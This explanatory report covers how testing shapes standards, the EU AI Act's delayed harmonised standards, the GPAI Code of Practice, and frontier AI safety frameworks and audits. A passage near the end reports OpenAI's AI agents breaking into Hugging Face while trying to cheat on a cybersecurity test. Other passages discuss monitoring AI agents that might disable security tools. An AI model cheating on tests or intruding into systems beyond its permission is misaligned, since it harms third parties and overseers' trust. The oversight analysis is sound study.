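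The dates in the five cases give some evidence of what came first. ARPA's free code was available before businesses joined the internet in large numbers, so it can't have been a response to their arrival. Developers were testing FHIR through the Argonaut Project by late 2014, about seven years before surveys found it in more than half of US hospitals. Both standards had working code and trials with other people's products before they had most of their users.

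More formal support often came later. Browsers had billions of users before their makers began the Interop project in 2022. USGBC introduced pilot credits 12 years after LEED, and W3C published its common format for accessibility test rules 11 years after WCAG 2.0. The IETF grants its highest status only to protocols already in wide use. OSI is the main exception, because its supporters set up testing organisations in the 1980s, before it had many users, and it never gained many. The order is not very informative for FIPS 140, because the same purchasing rule created both the demand for validated products and the need to test them.

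Early code and trials are therefore more likely to have increased uptake than later test suites and certificates, but their timing doesn't prove that they did. ARPA paid for the TCP/IP code because it had already chosen the protocol for its own network, so its backing may explain both the code and the first users. FHIR's developers likewise joined early trials because they already liked the design.

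### When testing changes the standard

Testing can improve a standard even if it doesn't bring in new users. One example is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standard for how accurate phasor measurement units (PMUs) must be. These units measure voltage and current on an electricity grid and stamp each measurement with a precise time, so operators can compare distant parts of the grid at the same moment.

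The 2005 version set limits only for steady conditions, in which the strength and frequency of the current stay constant. Testing led IEEE to extend the standard, according to *2014 NIST Assessment of Phasor Measurement Unit Performance* (Goldstein, 2016). In 2009 Brazil's grid operator commissioned tests from NIST that included some changing conditions. NIST used that experience to propose new tests to the IEEE committee, which put many of them into the 2011 version. The committee also based many of the new accuracy limits on NIST's measurements of real and simulated units.

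NIST then invited every manufacturer it knew of to submit a unit for testing against the 2011 version, and 12 sent production models or prototypes (Goldstein, 2013, *NIST 2013 Assessment of PMU Performance*). NIST kept the makers' names secret and gave each maker its own results. Many changed their hardware or software and sent the units back. Even after these changes, only 3 of 9 units passed every requirement and 2 more came close (Goldstein, 2014, *Lessons learned from the NIST assessment of PMUs*).

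Some of the failures came from the standard, not the units. NIST shared its results with the people drafting an amendment, who discussed them in depth while deciding on test methods and limits. IEEE published *Synchrophasor Measurements for Power Systems Amendment 1* in March 2014. It clarified some tests, removed ambiguities and adjusted several limits. IEEE (2014) acknowledged that a few of the 2011 requirements were impossible to meet even with the example models published in the standard. When NIST tested the amended model against the amended limits, it passed every test. Several commercial units still failed some of the tests, so the committee had not simply relaxed the limits until everything passed.

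*Standards Play A Key Role In Enabling Innovation*, a trade article in *In Compliance Magazine* that promotes IEEE's certification programme, reports that 80% of the units failed and that many passed after their makers changed them. It dates the tests to 2014, although NIST had begun them in 2012, and leaves out how many units still failed after the changes.

NIST's tests worked as structured feedback because the people who ran them had a direct route to the committee, and the committee was willing to consider that a failed test might reveal a fault in the standard itself. The tests are much weaker evidence that testing increases adoption. According to In Compliance Magazine, the US government's 2009 economic stimulus helped pay for more than 1,000 of these units. That money was available before the 2011 version of the standard existed and well before IEEE had a certification programme, which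 meant many utilities could buy the units without waiting for either.

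## The EU AI Act: duties postponed until standards are ready

In most of the earlier cases, a standard existed before a government required anyone to follow it. The European Union, by contrast, adopted the AI Act in 2024 while a committee was still drafting the standards meant to spell out the law's duties. Two years later, the EU postponed the main duties, partly because most of the standards were still missing.

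The Act regulates AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The next tier is "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers. Firms may sell these systems if they meet a long list of requirements. General-purpose models, such as large language models, have a separate chapter, and the EU has not postponed their developers' duties until standards are ready.

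### From a general duty to a presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product laws have tended to set only "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards. The AI Act follows this approach, requiring providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and allow for human oversight, with little detail on how to do so.

The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from European standards bodies. For high-risk AI, it asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC. The two bodies formed their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and national standards bodies appoint its experts. A working group writes a draft, which goes out for public comment in a stage called the enquiry. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote.

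The approved standard has no special legal status until the Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers, which is called presumption of conformity. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that the presumption shifts the burden of proof but leaves the duty in place. A provider may use another method, but then has to defend it line by line. An annex to each standard shows which clauses correspond to which parts of the law.

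In the adoption condition, presumption of conformity raises *s* because a provider who follows the standard faces less legal risk. It also lowers *c* because the provider no longer has to invent a way to prove compliance.

The European Commission described its review in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Reviewers use a checklist to assess whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible. They also check that requirements apply to the product rather than to the manufacturer's competence or resources.

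### What "an appropriate level of accuracy" could mean

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the level of accuracy and how it is measured. A tester can't check whether accuracy is "appropriate" without a measurable criterion, so a standard has to supply one.

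JTC 21 had not finished its standard on accuracy by late 2026, but Bisconti and Galisai describe what a workable requirement would contain. The provider would first declare the system's purpose and operating conditions. An evaluation plan would then name the test data, metrics and statistical analysis. The provider would report each result with its uncertainty and supply a test environment where an outsider can repeat the measurement.

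Suppose a firm sells software that decides which job applicants to shortlist. It tests the software on 500 past applications and compares the decisions with those of experienced recruiters. The software agrees with them on 460, so the firm claims an accuracy of 92%. If the 500 are a random sample of the applications the software will handle, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) ≈ 0.024

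The accuracy therefore probably lies between 89.6% and 94.4%. An assessor who measures 90.5% on another sample of the same size has not disproved the claim. With 5,000 applications, the margin would shrink to about 0.8 percentage points, and a result of 90.5% would be a reason to doubt the claim.

The average can also hide much worse results for one group. The software might be right about 423 of 450 applicants with unbroken careers (94%) but only 37 of 50 who had taken time off (74%), which still makes 460 in total. An assessor would want results for each relevant group and would also ask whether the recruiters had judged the second group fairly, because the software's score depends on their decisions.

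Many AI systems give different outputs when run twice on the same input. Bisconti and Galisai therefore define reproducibility as the stability of a measured property under controlled changes in conditions, rather than as identical outputs. In this example, a laboratory could repeat the test with fixed settings, then reword the applications slightly and report how much the accuracy changed.

None of this determines whether 92% is enough. Bisconti and Galisai think a general AI standard can't set a minimum, because an error rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the methods and that separate documents for each sector set the thresholds. Until someone writes such a document for recruitment, two firms could follow the same accuracy standard and sell products of very different quality.

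Bisconti and Galisai want the assessor's file to include, along with test results, a record that links each hazard to a safeguard and each safeguard to a test. The file should also include logs that allow an investigator to reconstruct an incident, and an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe. The provider should update it after retraining the model.

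The Act lets providers of recruitment software, and of most other high-risk systems that aren't part of a regulated product, assess their own systems and declare that they comply, though national authorities can check later. Providers of remote biometric identification systems may do the same only if they apply harmonised standards in full. Otherwise they need an independent body to do the assessment, which gives them an additional reason to follow the standards.

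### More than three years to the first standard

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. It replaced the request in June 2025, but sources disagree about the new deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives August 2025 and says the committee missed that too. Slides on the Council of the European Union's website give August 2026. Nearly all of the standards were late under either deadline.

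The drafts had problems with their content as well as their timing. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them against the Commission's checklist. They criticized the level of detail in the technical requirements and how the standards fitted together.

JTC 21 could not simply adopt the best-known international standard either. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of the management system.

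In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a positive result in the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee then deals with the enquiry comments in the standard's next version. CEN and CENELEC called this exceptional and temporary. It may save months, but it weakens feedback when it would be most useful. FHIR's developers could change difficult parts of the standard before vendors had built products on it, whereas AI providers might have to build to a text with known faults and then adapt to its replacement.

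The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. It seems to have gone through a vote after all, since CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records one closing in June 2026. CEN and CENELEC published it in the summer, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that providers who implement the standard are now presumed to comply with Article 17, which requires them to have a quality management system.

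EN 18286 sets requirements for a provider's procedures, such as how it controls its development process and keeps documents. A firm could follow all of them and still sell inaccurate software, just as a factory with an ISO 9001 certificate can still make poor products. The statement in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" is therefore an exaggeration. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) relays the more modest claim that the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify. ANEC, a consumer organisation that helped to write the standard, expects this to mean stronger safeguards.

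By late October 2026, the other standards the Commission had requested were still under development. Drafts dated July were on sale for logging (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, 2026) and cybersecurity (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, 2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published standards from JTC 21 and 35 in preparation, but the published count is a poor measure of progress on the Act because it includes a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard for the skills of AI ethicists.

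### Why the EU postponed the duties

Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said this was "about ensuring support tools like standards, specifications, and guidelines are in place", as TRT World reported. Under the proposal, the duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that these tools were available, and no later than fixed dates.

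Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept only the final dates. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The Council approved the change on 29 June 2026, according to Pala (2026), and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were originally due to apply.

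Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension, because the law doesn't link the new dates to the publication of standards. If JTC 21 is late again, the duties will start before the standards are ready. The delay also permanently exempts some products, because a system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A firm could therefore launch recruitment software in November 2027 and keep selling the same model without meeting the duties.

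Critics blame industry pressure for the delay. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked the Commission for a two-year pause. TRT World cites media reports that large US and European technology firms had lobbied for easier rules and that Washington had also raised concerns. UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates Siemens chair’s appointment as AI envoy*, citing Politico, describes Siemens as one of the main supporters of removing machinery from the Act's scope.

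The standards really were late, as the Commission said, and the committee had missed its first deadline before the companies published their letter. But the missing standards did not force a delay. Providers could have complied by other means, and Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance. It had reason to doubt that it could finish specifications faster than the committee. Still, it chose the delay that companies had asked for over the remedy in the Act. Lobbying probably influenced that choice, but the public record doesn't show how much.

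Postponing a duty until its standard is ready also creates an incentive to delay the standard. Companies that will be subject to the duty send experts to the committee, and they gain time if it works slowly. This incentive doesn't prove that anyone stalled, and the fixed dates now remove most of it.

Companies may not be ready even once the standards are finished. The US Justice Department postponed its web accessibility rule even though the version of WCAG it required had existed since 2018. The same could happen with EN 18286. Providers aren't required to have the quality management system it describes until December 2027, so *s* is small for now, and many firms may wait to adopt it.

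### Who writes the standards

The law gives these standards legal effects, but outsiders can't easily find out who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who began an inquiry in September 2025. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, as the Commission does for its own expert groups. The group also argued that large technology companies had too much influence on the drafts.

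The Commission answered that it didn't hold the affiliations. CEN and CENELEC's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Their code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

On the committee's balance, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. This is some evidence against the claim that industry dominates, but a count of experts doesn't show who has the time to write and defend a text. The Commission acknowledges that the consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business groups it funds find long standards projects costly. It says the environmental group appears to follow the AI work without taking an active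 part.

The two sides also disagree about the law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this applies only after a standard is cited in the Official Journal. Before then, it says, drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from their documents. Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

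The Commission's position is consistent, but it gives the public full access only when it is too late to change the text. Anyone may comment during the enquiry, but without the minutes they can't see why the committee rejected an earlier option. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure more openness from the organisations that write the standards, but she can't force it to comply (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

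### General-purpose models: a code instead of standards

The main duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them. All providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

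Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No harmonised standard for such protocols exists, and the Commission had not requested one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing. The Commission relies instead on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote with comments from about a thousand participants and published in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity.

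The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires a developer to write a framework for managing that risk, and many of the largest developers already had safety frameworks. The developer must consider at least four dangers: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

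For each danger, the developer defines levels of risk in advance, usually by what the model can do. For example, a model might reach one level if it gives an untrained person substantial help in making a known pathogen. The developer tests the model, compares the results with these levels, and decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards or hold back the model. The developer also sends a report on the model, normally before release, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

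The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Developers must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. These duties are clear, but the Code has no common test suite or thresholds, so two developers could both follow it while accepting different amounts of risk.

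Some of the Code's text has needed further explanation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the Code, covers just one of the chapter's ten commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The Code divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report interprets these terms and turns them into a checklist, which makes it a simple design tool.

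The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed despite warning that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts of the Code were harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules an overreach.

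Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. He had a point about some details. Article 55, for instance, requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't explicitly require outsiders to take part. Meta must still show the AI Office by other means that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information.

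The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with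 the AI Office. A year after the duty began, these companies had apparently not met one of its simplest requirements, even though the Commission had supplied a template.

A missing summary is easy to detect, but it is much harder to judge whether a developer has tested its model well enough for dangerous capabilities. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation, but without a harmonised standard it would first have to decide which tests to use and what result counts as a failure.

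## Frontier AI safety frameworks: the tests, tools and feedback that exist

There is no harmonised standard for testing the most capable AI models, so the most detailed requirements come from the companies that build them. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its models for dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards required if a model has them. It isn't a technical standard, because it binds at most the company that wrote it. Governments and companies endorsed such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and both the EU's Code of Practice and California law now expect the largest developers to have one.

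### From threshold to safeguard

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. One of its thresholds is for AI that speeds up AI research, because much faster progress could leave too little time to test models and build safeguards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they normally would in two.

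Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also look likely to lead to even faster progress.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes 2, the index alone can't show whether the pace had doubled. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that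 faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. This is weak evidence because it comes from interviews and informal polls. It also measures researchers' productivity, which Anthropic's policy distinguishes from the pace at which models improve.

Anthropic and METR had access to much of the same data but disagreed about the result. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, although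 most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In a report dated the day before, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

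It makes sense to let a company act on expectations, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them. A week earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged that in the past it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

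Most of the safeguards are still only planned. Anthropic intends to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans security research and systematic tests for misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that an AI system's developers did not intend. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications".

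For one of its planned safeguards, Anthropic set a measurable target: its own testers should find at least as many ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this target on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' findings from April to September. A laboratory could repeat such a comparison, but Anthropic set the target and judged the result itself.

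### Requirements that their author can change

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3, in February 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes the critic Nathan Calvin, who says the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing steps the company had taken for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. thezvi accepts that these steps were costly.

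The policy continued to change after February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updates to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Updates can make a threshold clearer or stricter, but readers can't compare the conclusions of successive reports unless they know what changed. Anthropic also decides when to change the thresholds.

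Anthropic later slowed down voluntarily. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Removing the commitment did not stop Anthropic from slowing down, but it left outsiders without a written rule for when it should.

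The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Amodei still thinks one company's practices can spread without a binding rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that other companies then take more interest in that practice. In the adoption condition, the chance to attract better staff would raise *s*. This is his own account, and he concedes that commercial competition also pushes companies towards lower standards.

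### Agreement on structure, less on risk

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards on risk management. All five have roughly the structure that the EU's Code of Practice requires, but they differ in terminology, who makes the decisions and what triggers outside involvement. For example, Anthropic gives a central role to a Responsible Scaling Officer, while OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group.

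Formal standards such as ISO 31000, which covers risk management in general, make top management accountable and require it to provide enough resources. Most frontier AI safety frameworks leave these responsibilities unclear or don't mention them. Formal standards also expect an organisation to justify the criteria it uses to judge a risk, whereas the frameworks often don't explain why a company chose a particular threshold or how a test result relates to the likelihood and severity of harm.

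The same capability can create very different risks. If 50 criminals a year try to break into power companies, each with a 1% chance of success, a new model that raises that chance to 3% increases the expected number of successful attacks from 0.5 to 1.5 a year. If only five criminals try, the number rises from 0.05 to 0.15. A test of the model would give the same result in both cases, so a threshold based only on capability can't distinguish between them, even though the added risk is ten times as large in the first.

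The frameworks are ahead of general risk standards in other respects. Some provide for reporting serious incidents and for outside testing of models, while the standards don't explicitly address incident reporting and rarely cover outside testing. Companies can also revise a framework within months, whereas ISO reviews its standards every five years. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two, using the frameworks for tests specific to frontier AI and the standards for discipline.

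Independent graders have been harsher. In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve frameworks against 65 risk-management criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so each company could have gained at least 17 percentage points by adopting practices its competitors already had. But SaferAI chose and weighted the criteria itself, and a good score would show only that a company had written a good policy.

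Evidence on whether companies do what they promise is scarcer. The closest systematic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept their promises to the US government. These promises are broader than the frameworks. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average score for protecting models against theft was 17%. Some companies may have had good security that they did not describe in public, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a company broke its promise.

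### Testing and auditing by outsiders

Two government bodies test frontier models: the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. Private and non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the state of such testing in December 2025. Most evaluators could use a model only through the ordinary customer interface. A few government pilots also included internal documents or the model's written reasoning. Companies usually arranged the tests under private contracts, and their public reports sometimes left out the methods or even the evaluator's name.

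Tests also tended to cover a single model at one moment. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor who is right about that model can still be wrong about the company. A developer might have a well-protected public product but also a more dangerous internal model with fewer safeguards, or it might change a filter or give the model a new tool the week after the audit. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

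Their proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off, and its written reasoning | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
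| 2 | Several months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety cases, staff interviews | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

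A level 1 auditor might report that a three-week test found no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This auditor relies mostly on what the company says and would miss deliberate concealment. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and compares its written rules with what staff do, but still assumes that the company isn't being actively deceptive. Only level 4 is meant to withstand determined cheating, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. For the near term, they recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 for the most advanced developers.

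Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to supervise them. This would resemble FIPS 140, where NIST accredits the laboratories. But FIPS laboratories test against a detailed standard, while their auditors would check a company against its own policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice. They describe standards for how companies work with outside assessors as "nascent".

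Two METR reviews from autumn 2026 show how much the terms of a review can vary even between one evaluator and one company. The lighter one is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing. The deeper one is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the evaluators saw extensive internal data and talked to staff. It resembles a level 2 audit in length and access, though it covered only one question. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

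Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would have shown competitors how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This concern is reasonable, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial interests. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and how much they mattered.

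### What laws and embedded evaluators check against

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires each of the largest developers to publish a framework, describe how it takes account of national and international standards, and follow the framework. The state can fine a developer that breaks its framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. The report adds that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

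California's SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company choose most of them. Calvin accuses Anthropic of being the first to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and says this framework has no binding provisions on the internal use of models. If he is right, the law gave Anthropic a reason to promise less in the document regulators can enforce. The law also doesn't require developers to hire an outside auditor, though they must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

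In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. After this incident, in September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI made a similar promise. The leaders of several large developers later signed a voluntary White House accord that provided for independent auditors.

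In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others responded by calling for several evaluators at each company, each free to publish its methods, findings and terms of access. They also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would start with how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned.

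The arrangements that followed only partly meet these conditions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Anthropic and Accenture had already set up a joint business group, which seems to conflict with the Forum's condition on commercial ties. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profit organisations, which would use their own funding.

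OpenAI named four outside organisations in November. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of them seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet.

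Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers one way to define the evaluator's task. The developer states its safety claims, and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove them. A developer might claim that its monitoring would catch an AI agent that tried to disable a security tool. The evaluator could check this by staging such attempts and counting how many the monitoring catches. This is close to conformance testing, except that the developer writes the requirement.

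| Arrangement | Who checks | What they check against |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California authorities | The developer's own framework and the law's reporting duties |
| METR's 2026 reviews | METR | Anthropic's risk claims and its own threshold |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Accredited auditors | Company policies, regulations and industry best practice |
| Apollo Research's proposal | Embedded evaluators | The developer's safety claims |
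| OpenAI's programme | Four outside organisations | Safety claims, within the scope each was given |

In every row, the developer wrote at least part of what the evaluators check. Such checks can reveal a broken promise, but a company that promises little can pass them more easily. Amodei's proposed law would go further and require tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Regulators could then block the training, internal use or release of a model if they considered the risk unacceptable, though someone would still have to define which risks qualify.

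### Software, guidance and safety cases

Evaluators already share some good tools. Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024, is free software for testing AI models. An Inspect test combines a set of tasks, instructions for running the model, and a method of scoring its answers. In a hacking test, each task might be to find a password hidden on a practice computer. Inspect lets the model type commands in a sealed-off environment, then checks whether the model found the password. Another evaluator can run the same test on a different model.

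The same software can still produce very different results depending on how many attempts the evaluator allows. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it will usually fail when given one attempt, but with ten it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Inspect can run either version but doesn't determine how many attempts a safety threshold should allow, so in the terms used for older standards, it is closer to a testing machine than to an agreed test suite.

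In January 2026, NIST published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which begins to address such choices. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the result. An evaluator who follows it should disclose enough for others to understand the test. The guidance is voluntary, but it can make two developers' results easier to compare. It sets no pass mark for dangerous capabilities, so it does not establish whether either model is safe enough.

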